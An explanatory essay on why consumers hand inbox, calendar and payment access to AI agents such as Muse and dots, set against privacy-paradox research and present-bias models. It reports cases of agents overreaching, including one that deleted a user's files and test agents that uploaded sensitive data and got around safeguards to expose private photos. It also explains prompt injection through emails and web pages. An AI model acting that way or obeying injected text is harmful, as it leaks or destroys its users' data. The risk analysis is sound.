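# Why consumers hand risky tasks to AI agents, and what the privacy paradox predicts

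## What people delegate to AI agents and what can go wrong

An AI agent answers questions, as a chatbot does, but also takes actions for the user, such as sending email, buying goods or running programs. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of a message from a coworker: a chatbot helps the user word a reply, while an agent can in theory read the message, work out what the user might want to say and send the response. This makes an agent riskier, because the user can read a chatbot's bad suggestion and ignore it, but an agent may send a bad reply before the user has seen it.

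Delegating to an AI agent means giving it a task and the access it needs to carry it out, such as access to an email account, a calendar, files or a payment card. People have long delegated to secretaries, travel agents and accountants, and the companies selling AI agents compare their products to this kind of help. In CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compares giving work to his company's agent with giving it to a chief of staff, but an agent, unlike a chief of staff, has no job to lose.

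### Muse and dots

Two products brought this kind of agent to a general audience in the autumn of 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse on 8 September for adults in the United States. Users message it in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, expects the free tier to be enough for the vast majority of users. Meta brought Muse to the UK in November (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*) and to the EU in December.

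OpenAI announced its competing agents, called dots, on 29 September. Each dot also has its own cloud computer and browser. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. At first, personal accounts needed ChatGPT's Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, to use dots. On 2 December OpenAI added dots to the $20 Plus plan and opened them to subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

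Agents of this kind existed before that autumn. OpenAI released one in July 2025, and its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described an agent that could plan a breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. The main difference is that Muse and dots keep running. A user can give them a standing goal and leave, and they may later make suggestions the user didn't request.

One product has a free tier and the other a $20 plan, so money is not much of a barrier. Users mostly hand over access. Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) lists an inbox, a calendar, smart home accounts and a working payment card as requirements for using Muse the way Meta intends, and SiliconANGLE adds financial, health and fitness apps. Users of both products choose which accounts to connect, but someone who connects none has something close to a chatbot with a browser.

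### One trip, step by step

Both companies advertise travel as a task for their agents. *Meet Muse* (2026), Meta's announcement of the EU launch, advertises booking a ski weekend in the French Alps. Suppose a traveller has a cousin's wedding in Lisbon in May. She connects her inbox, calendar and a payment card to a personal agent and asks it to book the trip for under $1,500 and have her home by Monday night.

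She first has to grant the agent access, which she will probably do once, at set-up. Axios reports that Muse separates permission to read from permission to write, and that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. So she could let the agent read her mail without letting it send any. But she can't easily pick out the right messages in advance, since finding them is part of the job. The booking needs perhaps four emails: the invitation, a note about the venue, an old hotel receipt and something with her frequent-flyer number. To let the agent find them, she gives it access to the whole inbox, which also holds her payslips, a letter from her doctor and the messages that let her reset passwords on other sites.

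The agent then takes the date and venue from the invitation, checks the calendar for clashing meetings, and opens airline and hotel sites in its browser. Some of the text it reads comes from people the traveller knows, but much of it comes from strangers, because anyone can email her or publish a web page.

The agent then fills in the passenger form, pays for the flight, reserves a room, emails the cousin an arrival time and blocks out the days in the calendar, perhaps all while the traveller is asleep.

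The traveller can intervene before the task by connecting fewer accounts or narrowing the agent's permissions. While the task runs, her main opportunity is the permission prompt, a request for her to approve one action before the agent takes it. Muse can show this prompt before sending an email or making a purchase, according to *Meta's new AI can read your emails, spend your money* (Lacsina). With dots, US subscribers approve purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a new activity view where users can monitor, stop or redirect work in progress. Afterwards, the traveller can cancel the booking, if the fare allows it, and disconnect her accounts.

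Meta designed the agent to take most steps without a prompt. Its executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse prompts only for sensitive actions and lets previously authorised, lower-risk ones go ahead. Unless the traveller watches the browser, her one real decision comes at the payment screen, which shows a flight and a price but not which emails the agent opened or what the hotel pages contained.

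The traveller's access grant can also outlast her trip. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that Dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, subject to a read-only limit. The limit prevents purchases during those checks, but in October Dots may still be able to read the inbox she connected for a wedding in May.

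### Three sources of loss

Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, would like an agent to order things and pay his bills, but he won't give Muse or dots his email or banking details. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* he gives two reasons: someone could take advantage of the agent (usually called prompt injection), or the agent could go beyond what its user told it to do (overreach). The provider's own use of the data can also cause losses, even without an attacker or a malfunction.

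**Prompt injection** is an attack in which text the agent reads, such as a web page or email, contains instructions that the agent follows. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes the underlying weakness as untrusted data competing with trusted instructions. In the traveller's case, the untrusted data could be a hotel listing or an unsolicited email. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta's own account of the product's security, concedes that attackers will sometimes reach any agent of this kind through the data it reads. It also says Meta offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection affecting a single user.

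An attacker can take money at once, but the traveller will probably find the charge on her statement and can often dispute it. The harm from copied information tends to come later, perhaps as identity fraud, and by then she has little chance of tracing it to a hotel search. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, from the computer security company Sophos, stresses that the agent acts with the user's own privileges and that the user never sees the attack. The UT Austin slides point out that recovery tools can restore files but cannot undo a disclosure. Some of the harm is what economists call an externality, because it falls on people who did not choose to use an agent. The inbox contains the cousin's home address and years of messages from colleagues.

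**Overreach** occurs when an agent does more than its user would have authorised, without an attacker causing it. The traveller's agent might buy a non-refundable ticket when she only wanted to hold a seat, or write to her manager to say she will be away. Real cases have been worse. Axios mentions a viral post by Summer Yue, who works at Meta, about an agent made with the software OpenClaw that deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Lacsina relays a Reuters report on Meta's internal testing of Muse, in which employees described an agent that uploaded sensitive information without permission and another that got around safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos. Meta did not comment on those incidents, but its vice president of AI products, Vishal Shah, said the company had delayed Muse to improve security and that nobody could guarantee it would never make a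 mistake.

Losses from overreach usually happen quickly, and the user can usually see them, such as an unexpected charge or an empty folder. Some are reversible. Deleted files can be restored from a backup and a flexible fare can be refunded, but an upload of private photos, like any other disclosure, is hard to undo, and it may also go unnoticed. Most of the harm falls on the user, and some falls on whoever receives the mistaken email or holds a table for a guest who isn't coming. Other businesses can be harmed even when agents do exactly what their users asked. Axios reports that services are preparing for large numbers of agents competing for the same tickets and reservations, and that the restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use agents.

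**The provider's own use of the data** is the least dramatic of these losses and the hardest to assess. An agent's provider handles the user's requests and any material the agent needs to answer them. By default, Meta may use the queries that Muse sends to Meta's models, but users can switch this off. Lacsina reports that they can also opt out of having their interactions train those models. Meta says it does not share what is stored on the user's virtual computer with its advertising systems. Muse carries no advertising, though Wang told Axios that the company is exploring ways to earn money from commerce. In September, Meta was also working on a confidential version whose contents the company could not see, and hoped to release it by the end of the year.

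For some users this isn't a loss, because they know the terms and don't mind them. For those who would mind, any harm is delayed and nearly invisible, because nothing on the traveller's screen changes when her request about Lisbon becomes training data. She can opt out of future use more easily than anyone can remove what a model has already learned. Her correspondents are again in a weaker position, since the opt-out setting belongs to her. How much this matters depends on how far one trusts the provider to keep to its terms. Meta's record includes a $5 billion penalty for privacy violations, which the US Federal Trade Commission imposed in 2019.

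Users notice some of these losses but not others. A traveller who finds that her agent made the wrong booking will tighten its permissions. If someone has copied her mail, she can't tell that anything went wrong, so she has no reason to change anything.

### Why more access brings both more use and more danger

Sheasha writes that Muse "is most useful when you connect it to your email" and to other systems, such as a car or a home. On the trip, a traveller who didn't connect her inbox would have to find the invitation and type in the details. Without the calendar, she would have to check the dates herself, and without the card, she would have to go through the checkout. Each connection saves her a chore, but an attacker could exploit it, an overreaching agent could misuse it, and the provider could learn from it.

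A rule of thumb from computer security makes the conflict more exact. Sophos describes the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted inputs, access sensitive systems, and change things in the outside world. The trip-booking agent does all three, because it reads strangers' web pages, has the inbox and the card, and can pay and send. The traveller could bring it within the rule by giving something up:

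- If she takes away its power to pay and send, the agent becomes a planner, and she makes the bookings.
- If she takes away the inbox, the calendar and the card, she has to supply the details and the payment herself.
- If she keeps it away from web pages and email written by strangers, it can hardly book a trip at all.

Each option leaves her with some of the work she wanted to hand off. Sophos also acknowledges that agents can do valuable work within such limits, but that the people who deploy them want them to use private data, take in outside information and act, all at once.

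However, each connected account adds risk whether or not the task needs it. Connecting a health app wouldn't help with the Lisbon booking, but it would give the agent another set of records to leak. Connecting many accounts to one agent also increases the harm that an ordinary software flaw can do. According to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), an outside researcher found a flaw in Muse in late September that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine and the sensitive information there, and Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning.

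Informed people settle this trade-off differently. Kovetz is tempted to use an agent but doesn't give it access to his accounts. Ortiz, a technology reporter who considered herself one of the biggest sceptics of such agents, opened the dots tab on her phone, found the set-up easy, and was soon getting unprompted observations that amazed her. Two people can't show what the public does, but Ortiz saw the benefit on her screen almost immediately, while much of the harm Kovetz fears would come later and be harder to see.

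Consumer researchers described a similar pattern, the privacy paradox, well before companies sold AI agents. It is the reported gap between how much people say they value privacy and how little they do or pay to protect it. Researchers dispute how large the gap is and whether it is a paradox. Applied to agents, it raises three questions. Why do people accept the risk of connecting an agent to their inbox and payment card? How does their willingness affect the companies that decide when to release agents and with what safeguards? And what changes the risks people take or reduces the resulting harm?

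## The privacy paradox: the experiments and the dispute over them

Kokolakis (2015), in *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour*, traces the term "privacy paradox" to Brown in 2001 and to Norberg, Horne and Horne in 2007. In 2006, Susan Barnes applied it to American teenagers, who gave personal information freely to join social networks and were then surprised when their parents read their online journals. The teenagers had misjudged who could see what they wrote, a mistake people can make however much they value privacy.

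Norberg, Horne and Horne asked students which pieces of personal information they would be willing to disclose, and some weeks later had someone request the same information from them. The students disclosed more than they had said they would. This study compared intentions with behaviour for the same items. Most later studies compare behaviour with a general level of concern, and much of the dispute over the paradox concerns this looser comparison.

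### What people disclosed

In December 2000, researchers at Humboldt University in Berlin opened an online shop for compact cameras and winter jackets, with an animated sales assistant called Luci (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001, *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*). Volunteers, nearly all of them students, filled in a questionnaire about privacy and then went shopping. They paid for any purchases with their own money, with a one-in-ten chance of a 60% discount. Luci had 56 multiple-choice questions and used the answers to rank the products. Some questions were about the product, such as how strong a zoom the shopper wanted. Others were unrelated to it, such as how photogenic or conceited the shopper was. Every question had a "no answer" button.

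Before the questions began, shoppers saw an unexplained request for their home address, which they could skip by clicking a second button. Everyone had also signed one of two privacy statements. The milder one listed their rights under EU law. Under the harsher one, their data would go to an anonymous organisation for unknown uses.

The 171 people in the final analysis answered about 86% of Luci's questions. Spiekermann and colleagues had used the questionnaire to sort them into four groups. The response rate of the most worried group, the "privacy fundamentalists", was only ten percentage points lower than that of the least worried. The choice of privacy statement made no significant difference. Spiekermann and colleagues concluded that most participants did not live up to their stated preferences.

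The home addresses fit that conclusion less well. Of the 50 fundamentalists, 13 gave an address, which is odd because the shop had no use for it, but they were less than half as likely to do so as the least worried shoppers, 27 of whom gave one out of 42. So concern predicted whether shoppers would identify themselves much better than it predicted how freely they talked to Luci. One likely reason is that answering Luci improved the recommendations, while leaving an address brought the shopper nothing. Another is that many people who worry about privacy aren't thinking of details like the camera zoom they want.

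A later field experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested how little it takes to change such choices. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2017 and came out in a journal in 2026, reports the experiment, which was part of the university's rollout of free Bitcoin to its undergraduates. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

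The addresses belonged to the students' friends, so this result shows how little students needed to be paid to expose someone else, though it gets quoted as evidence that people will sell their own privacy for a pizza. Exposing others is perhaps more relevant to AI agents, because a user who connects an inbox also exposes everyone who has written to it.

The students also had to choose a digital wallet to hold the Bitcoin, and the wallets differed in how much of the students' own data they exposed to companies, the public and the government. Athey and colleagues, whose experiment covered all 4,494 undergraduates, randomised the order in which the wallets appeared. Because looking past the first options took a little effort, the order affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their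 choices closer to those preferences, and reassuring but irrelevant information made them more willing to give up data.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, found a similar effect of small frictions in a field experiment on cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. When the design was not manipulated, users accepted all cookies more than half of the time. When the researchers put some options behind extra clicks, users shifted strongly towards the options that were still easy to reach. If an extra click can change the choice, then the choice is weak evidence of how much a user cares about privacy, whether they accepted or declined.

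All these studies either took place in unusual settings or looked at a single kind of choice. The largest body of evidence on everyday behaviour comes from Alipay, a Chinese payment app with more than 900 million active users. Alipay hosts over two million mini-programs, small apps from other companies for services such as bike hire and food ordering. When a user first opens one, it requests data that may be just a nickname or may include a national ID number and a credit score. A user who refuses can't use the service.

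Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Privacy and Digital Demand*, surveyed Alipay users in July 2020 about whether the effects of sharing information with mini-programs concerned them. They matched the answers of 10,875 mini-program users to Alipay's records of what each person had agreed to. The table gives averages per user for the 13 months up to the survey and the 17 months after it. Each share is the number of mini-programs authorised divided by the number opened for the first time.

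| Stated concern | Opened, before | Authorised, before | Share | Opened, after | Authorised, after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconcerned | 14.3 | 11.2 | 78% | 27.8 | 22.5 | 81% |
| Concerned | 15.5 | 11.5 | 74% | 32.8 | 24.6 | 75% |
| Very concerned | 16.3 | 11.3 | 69% | 33.4 | 23.8 | 71% |

Chen and colleagues read the totals as confirming the paradox. Worried users shared data with as many mini-programs as unworried ones before the survey, and with slightly more afterwards. The pattern held when they controlled for age, gender, city, experience with Alipay and the mini-programs involved.

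The more worried people were, the larger the share of requests they turned down. They still shared just as much overall because they opened more mini-programs. The totals are the better measure of how exposed these users are, but the share of requests refused is better evidence of whether people act on their concerns, and it seems that they do, a little.

Chen and colleagues argue that worried users agreed to share data because they had greater demand for the mini-programs. They used the ones they had authorised more often than other users did, so they had more to gain from sharing. Heavy use may itself cause worry. After an incident in January 2018 made Alipay users more aware of privacy, heavy users were more likely than light users to cancel their data sharing.

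Some caution is warranted. The researchers sent the survey to 2.5 million people and got 14,250 completed responses, mostly from more active users, who may differ from others in how their use relates to their worry. Alipay helped run the survey, and two of the four authors worked at the Luohan Academy, a research institute founded by Alipay's affiliate Alibaba. The finding that worried customers keep sharing because they like the services is convenient for Alipay. But the records show what people did, and the totals would be hard to explain if concern strongly limited use.

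### Two prices for the same privacy

If people share data for small rewards, the size of the reward might seem to show how much they value privacy. Economists call a preference inferred from people's choices a revealed preference, and they can measure this one in two ways. *Willingness to accept* is the lowest payment for which someone would give up privacy they already have. *Willingness to pay* is the most someone would spend to get privacy they don't have.

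Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, write these definitions with a utility function u(w, p), which gives a person's wellbeing at wealth w and privacy p. If p₁ is more privacy and p₀ is less, then:

- u(w + WTA, p₀) = u(w, p₁)
- u(w − WTP, p₁) = u(w, p₀)

In the first line, WTA is the payment that exactly makes up for losing privacy, and in the second, WTP is the price that exactly offsets the benefit of gaining it. Even in standard theory the two amounts can differ, because people may value privacy more when they are richer, but the difference should be trivial for small sums.

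The researchers tested this at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. They recruited 349 women to fill in a survey, which was a decoy, and offered each a gift card for completing it. Of these women, 92.3% came back to collect one. One card held $10 and was anonymous. The other held $12, and the researchers would be able to link purchases on it to the shopper's name. All the women in the four main groups faced these same two options, but they came to them differently:

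- Of those who received the anonymous card and could swap it for the $12 one, 52.1% kept it.
- Of those who chose freely and read about the anonymous card first, 42.2% took it.
- Of those who chose freely and read about the identified card first, 26.7% took the anonymous one.
- Of those who received the identified card and could swap it for the $10 one, 9.7% did so.

In a fifth group, the anonymous card was also worth more, and 95.7% of shoppers chose it, so they evidently understood the offer. Swapping took a few seconds because both bins of cards were within reach.

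Shoppers in all the main groups would leave with either a $10 card and privacy or a $12 card without it, so standard theory predicts the same split in every group. But people who started with privacy were five times as likely to end up with it as people who had to give up $2 for it. The usual explanation is loss aversion, which means that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, whether it is $2 or anonymity. The order in which shoppers read about the cards also seemed to matter, but the difference was only marginally significant.

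Acquisti and colleagues turned these shares into a ratio. If everyone who protected her data valued it at $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing, the average value was $1.04 among women who started with the anonymous card and $0.19 among those who started with the identified one. Willingness to accept was thus 5.47 times willingness to pay, compared with an average ratio of 2.92 for ordinary private goods. Because the $2 cancels out, the ratio only compares two percentages. It shows that the starting point mattered a great deal, but it doesn't establish what privacy was worth to anyone in dollars.

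This is a problem for every study that reports one price. Kokolakis cites research in which internet users valued their browsing history at about €7. Acquisti and colleagues cite another study in which Americans valued protection against errors, improper access and secondary use of their data at $30.49 to $44.62. The figures might differ because the goods do, but the method alone could produce a large gap. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes a survey in which most people in one group would not pay a dollar to avoid behavioural advertising, and most people in another would not accept a dollar to allow it. Someone could use this survey to argue either that privacy is worth less than a dollar or that it is worth more.

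A market price helps people decide what an ordinary good is worth to them, but privacy rarely has one. People mostly trade it as part of a deal for something else, such as a loyalty card or a free app, so it is hard to separate how much they value privacy from how much they value what they get in return. Acquisti and colleagues also suspect that people who feel they have little privacy value it less, so they accept offers for their data and end up with even less privacy, which lowers their valuation further.

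### Whether it is a paradox

The legal scholar Daniel Solove, the best-known critic of the paradox, argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that the surveys measure attitudes to privacy in general, while the experiments record decisions about giving particular data to a particular recipient for a particular benefit. Someone can think privacy very important and still tell a camera shop how often she takes photos, because she judges the risk of that one disclosure to be low. Since people can value privacy without keeping everything secret, Solove concludes that such decisions don't show that they care little about privacy, or that they don't want the law to protect it.

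Good evidence shows that people distinguish between contexts. Cofone's literature review cites research in which people valued offline data, such as a birth date, three times as much as online data, such as browsing history. Acquisti and colleagues describe an experiment by Tsai and others in which people paid moderately more to buy from sites with better privacy, but only when the researchers made the privacy information prominent. Later studies by other groups also found both the extra payment and its dependence on prominent information.

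Chen and colleagues believe Solove's criticism does not apply to their Alipay study, because they asked specifically about sharing data with mini-programs. When they asked about privacy in digital services generally, 93% of respondents said they were very concerned, compared with 46% when they asked about mini-programs. This supports Solove's point about measurement, because a study using the general question would have exaggerated the gap between concern and behaviour. Chen and colleagues still found that more concerned users shared no less data overall when they used the narrower question. As a check on the answers, they also found that people who expressed more concern were more likely to cancel an authorisation and to change Alipay's default privacy settings.

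I think this answers only part of the objection.

The narrower question still covers every mini-program, and a user can worry about mini-programs in general but trust the one she uses to rent a bicycle. Nobody has asked these users about each request just before they accepted it. Norberg, Horne and Horne came closer by matching the items in their two measures. They still found a gap, although it was between intentions and behaviour, and their participants were students.

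A 2017 meta-analysis by Lemi Baruh and colleagues combined 166 studies and found modest links between privacy concern and behaviour. People with more concerns shared less information, used online services less and took more steps to protect themselves, but concern did not predict whether they used social networks. Many of the studies relied on people's own reports of what they did, which may make attitudes and behaviour look more consistent than they are. Still, a modest link is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the paradox, in which concern makes no difference, and it fits the Berlin addresses and the Alipay refusals well.

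In 2019, Nora Draper and Joseph Turow offered digital resignation as another reason why concerned people might do little. Resigned people want control over their data but believe they can't have it, a feeling Draper and Turow argued that companies encourage. People who have given up and people who never cared both click "accept", so researchers can't tell them apart from a record of clicks. If both groups had an easy and effective way to refuse, the resigned people would probably use it and the indifferent people would ignore it.

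The gift card experiment comes close to such a test. Hardly any of the women given a card without anonymity paid to get it, but about half of those given an anonymous card turned down $2 to give up their anonymity. This is roughly what resignation would predict, though loss aversion predicts it too.

Chen and colleagues reject resignation as an explanation for data sharing on Alipay, because their respondents turned down 26.5% of data requests on average. That rules out people who accept everything, but a person could still refuse mini-programs she can do without and feel she has no real choice about the ones she needs. Refusing a request on Alipay always means losing the service, so we can't tell from the records what she would have done if she could have refused and still used it.

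Cofone thinks the main problem is that people can't tell what will happen to their data, so they can't weigh it properly. The usual rival explanation is present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate gains and losses. To separate the two, Cofone looked at what people would pay for. Someone who expects to give in to temptation should pay to commit to a private option early, whereas someone who lacks information should pay to decide later.

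In the experiment, 357 Americans could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if a website published their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if it did not. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more details about the website, and all the vouchers would arrive on the same date. When neither option cost extra, 22% waited and 25% took the private voucher at once. The share who waited fell to 14% when waiting cost a dollar, and the share who took the private voucher at once fell to 10% when choosing at once cost a dollar.

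Cofone concludes that uncertainty drives these decisions more than temptation does, but the evidence is fairly weak. The last two percentages represent 17 and 12 people. With about 120 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The test also can't detect people who give in to temptation without expecting to, since, as Cofone acknowledges, they wouldn't pay for either option.

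A less prominent result may matter more for understanding convenience. When choosing immediately cost a dollar, 35 of the 120 people in the group paid it and took the voucher that published their details. Paying got them nothing sooner, and they could have had the same voucher and an extra dollar by choosing a week later. Some may have misread the offer or doubted that the follow-up email would come, but many probably wanted to be finished. Cofone gives the same explanation for why most people in the free-choice group didn't wait either. If they did want to be finished, more people paid to avoid a small chore than to protect their privacy.

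### From disclosing data to delegating actions

Of these settings, Alipay's mini-programs are the most similar to an AI agent, because users must grant lasting access to get a service. If agents follow the same pattern, their heaviest users may well be worried about them, and widespread concern in a survey would be a poor predictor of how many people will connect their accounts.

People may also leave that access in place. Between January 2013 and July 2020, 48% of the Alipay respondents cancelled at least one authorisation, but the average respondent cancelled only about 5% of the authorisations for mini-programs they had used. On this evidence, the traveller who connected her inbox to book a trip to a wedding would probably not disconnect it when she got home.

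The gift-card result suggests that her caution will depend on whether she starts with privacy or without it. Before she connects her inbox, she is like the shopper with the anonymous card: she has privacy and would be giving it up for convenience. She starts without privacy for the queries that Muse sends to Meta's models, because Meta may use them unless she changes a setting. She might therefore hesitate to connect her inbox but never change the setting, even if both losses of privacy would bother her equally. This is an inference from a $2 choice at a mall, and the convenience of an agent could easily outweigh the effect.

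The older results may not carry over directly to AI agents, partly because the stakes are higher. Participants in these experiments risked having researchers see their purchases or a website publish their favourite drink. An agent with a payment card can spend the user's money, and one with access to files can delete them. People may be far more careful when the possible loss is direct and financial, but they also stand to gain more, since an agent can save hours of work. Because both the risks and the benefits are larger, the size of the gap between concern and behaviour in the older studies is a poor guide to its size for agents.

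Users can also see some of an agent's mistakes, such as a wrong booking, but they seldom find out what happened to their data. Experience should therefore improve their caution about spending and bookings, but not their caution about data. After twenty correct bookings, a user has good reason to trust the agent to book flights, but she may also come to trust it with her email, even though the bookings are poor evidence that nobody has copied it.

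In the older experiments, people also decided on each disclosure themselves. Luci's customers read a question and chose whether to answer it. Someone who delegates a task decides once what the agent can access, and the agent then selects what to pass on. Her behaviour can therefore go against her preferences without her choosing to disclose anything. In *Can Humans Oversee Agents to Prevent Privacy Leakage?*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) had 300 people compare their own messages with an agent's drafts. Only 9.7% fitted the classic pattern of knowingly valuing privacy and giving it away in their own writing. Many more approved a draft containing sensitive details they had not noticed.

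## A model of the decision to delegate

When the traveller connects her inbox to book a trip, she saves herself an evening of chores now and accepts a chance of losing something later. Economists have a simple model for choices with this timing. It separates impatience from ignorance of the risk, which look the same to an observer, and shows where each is likely to cause harm. The dollar figures in the examples are illustrative, not estimates of what real agents cost their users.

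### Benefits now, losses later

Let b be the benefit of delegating a task today, which is mostly the time and bother the user saves, minus the trouble of setting up the agent. Let p be the chance that delegating leads to a loss, and L the size of that loss. The expected loss is pL, so a 0.3% chance of losing $2,000 is an expected loss of $6. If the benefit is worth $5, a patient and well-informed user declines to delegate.

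Two more numbers can change her mind. β (beta) is the weight she puts on everything that happens after today. Someone with β = 1 has no present bias, and someone with β = 0.7 treats every later dollar as 70 cents, whether it arrives next week or next year. θ (theta) is the share of the true expected loss that she takes into account. If she thinks the risk is half what it really is, her θ is 0.5, and if she exaggerates the risk, it is above 1. She delegates when

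b > βθpL

With β = 0.7 and θ = 1, she compares $5 with $4.20 and accepts. A user with β = 1 and θ = 0.7 makes the same comparison, so we can't tell from one decision whether she is impatient or misinformed. Often she is a little of both. With β and θ each at 0.85, she compares $5 with about $4.34 and accepts, although neither fault alone would have led her to accept.

L covers only the user's own losses, so harm to the people who wrote to her counts only if she cares about it. The MIT students gave up friends' addresses for a pizza, which suggests that many people care only a little about such harm.

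The model's treatment of time comes from Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. Laibson took a formula that Phelps and Pollak had devised in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones, and applied it to one person at different dates:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is wellbeing today, u₁ is wellbeing one period from now, and δ is ordinary discounting, which gives wellbeing steadily less weight the further away it is. Over a year δ is close to 1, so the examples leave it out. β applies only to the step from today to later, so someone with a low β can sincerely plan to start saving next year and then want to put it off again when next year comes. Laibson showed that consumers who foresee this would lock their money in assets they can't sell quickly, such as pensions and houses.

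Acquisti (2004), in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*, used the same formula to explain how people can value privacy in surveys and then fail to protect it. A survey respondent considers making a future effort to avoid a loss that would come later still. β reduces the weight of both equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and she truthfully says that protection is worth the effort. When the time comes to act, the effort is immediate and β reduces only the weight of the loss. She may then decide not to make the effort, even though her view of the risk hasn't changed.

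Present bias offers an elegant account of the privacy paradox, but it has a limited effect on a single decision. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) point out in *Doing It Now or Later* that a present-biased person will take a reward today in exchange for a later cost up to 1/β times as large. With β = 0.7, a user will accept an expected loss of up to $7.14 for a $5 benefit, while a patient user will accept up to $5. Present bias therefore changes the user's decision only when the expected loss is between those amounts, and it costs her at most $2.14 on average. To accept an expected loss of $50 for the same benefit, she would need a β of 0.1 or lower, which is hard to believe. Ignorance has no such limit, because someone who has never heard of prompt injection may leave it out of her decision altogether, however large the expected loss.

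O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress that β treats "now" as the moment when people experience a cost or benefit, which may not be when money changes hands. The traveller's immediate benefit is avoiding a chore tonight, since the wedding is months away whether or not she uses an agent. A wrong booking that she discovers within minutes is almost immediate too, so present bias gives her little reason to discount it, but she gives the lower weight to identity theft next year. Present bias should therefore make people more careless about their email than about their payment card.

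But if connecting an agent took a whole evening, a present-biased user might put it off even if the agent was well worth having. Present bias predicts quick adoption only when the agent is easy to start and useful at once, as the reporter Ortiz found with dots.

### Why users put off protection

Present bias can do much more damage after the user has delegated. Suppose she could narrow her agent's permissions and disconnect the accounts it doesn't need. This takes c = $10 of effort today and cuts the chance of a $2,000 loss from 0.2% to 0.05% a month. Her expected loss falls from $4 to $1 a month, a saving of s = $3 a month or $36 over a year, so a patient user makes the changes at once.

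A present-biased user can also do it next month. Her two options look like this from today:

- If she acts now, she pays the full cost and gets twelve months of savings at the lower weight: −c + β(12s).
- If she acts next month, the cost also gets the lower weight, but she loses one month of savings: −βc + β(11s).

Subtracting one from the other leaves a simple rule. She postpones when

c > β(c + s)

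With β = 0.7, she compares $10 with 0.7 × $13 = $9.10, so she waits. If she is a naive user, meaning she wrongly expects to be patient later, she believes she is giving up only one month's saving. But she faces the same comparison the next month and waits again, and this continues until four months remain. The savings left are then $12, which she values at $8.40, so she no longer thinks the job is worth doing. In total, she gives up $36 in savings to avoid $10 of effort.

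On the first day she preferred doing the job to never doing it, since she valued the year's savings at $25.20 even after discounting them. Her mistake was to mispredict her own behaviour. A sophisticated user, who has the same β but knows it, would put the job off once and do it in the second month, because she would foresee a longer delay otherwise. Her present bias would cost her $3.

The rule comes from *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000), which models a task that takes effort once and pays off in every later period. The version here adds a one-year limit. Three of its consequences are relevant to AI agents.

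A modest cut in effort can have a large effect. Under this rule, the user acts at once if the effort c is below βs/(1 − β), which is $7 here. If a company simplified its settings so that the job took $6 of effort instead of $10, the user would go from never doing it to doing it immediately. A cut from $10 to $8 would not change her behavior.

She needn't be completely naive to put the task off for ever. Suppose her β is 0.7 and she expects it to be 0.8 next month. A person with β = 0.8 would compare $10 with $10.40 and act, so each month she expects to act the next month, and waits. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that for any degree of naivety, however slight, there is some task that the person will put off for ever.

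They also show that an extra option can leave the user worse off. Suppose the settings page offers a quick fix that takes $2 of effort and saves $1 a month. If that is the only option, the user does it immediately, because $2 is less than 0.7 × $3. If the page also offers the full review, she prefers the review, plans to do it next month, and does neither for the first seven months.

Acquisti worked through a similar case for privacy, with made-up numbers and β = ½. The cost of protection rises from 5 to 6 to 8 over three periods, and the expected cost of an intrusion in the following period rises from 7 to 9 to 15. A naive person halves the later cost each time, finds the result smaller than the cost of protection, and waits until she faces the 15. A sophisticated person protects herself in the second period, at a cost of 6. Both know the risks from the start, and Acquisti concluded that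 more information would not be enough to protect people's privacy.

Knowing one's own weakness doesn't always help, though. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with one free cinema ticket and four Saturdays, on which the films get steadily better. A patient person waits for the last film. A naive person with β = ½ waits until the third. A sophisticated person with the same β goes to the first and worst film, because she knows she would give in before the last one anyway. A user waiting for companies to make agents safer might similarly reason that she will connect her inbox sooner or later, so she may as well do it today. An interviewer who heard this reasoning would probably record it as resignation.

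### How strong present bias is

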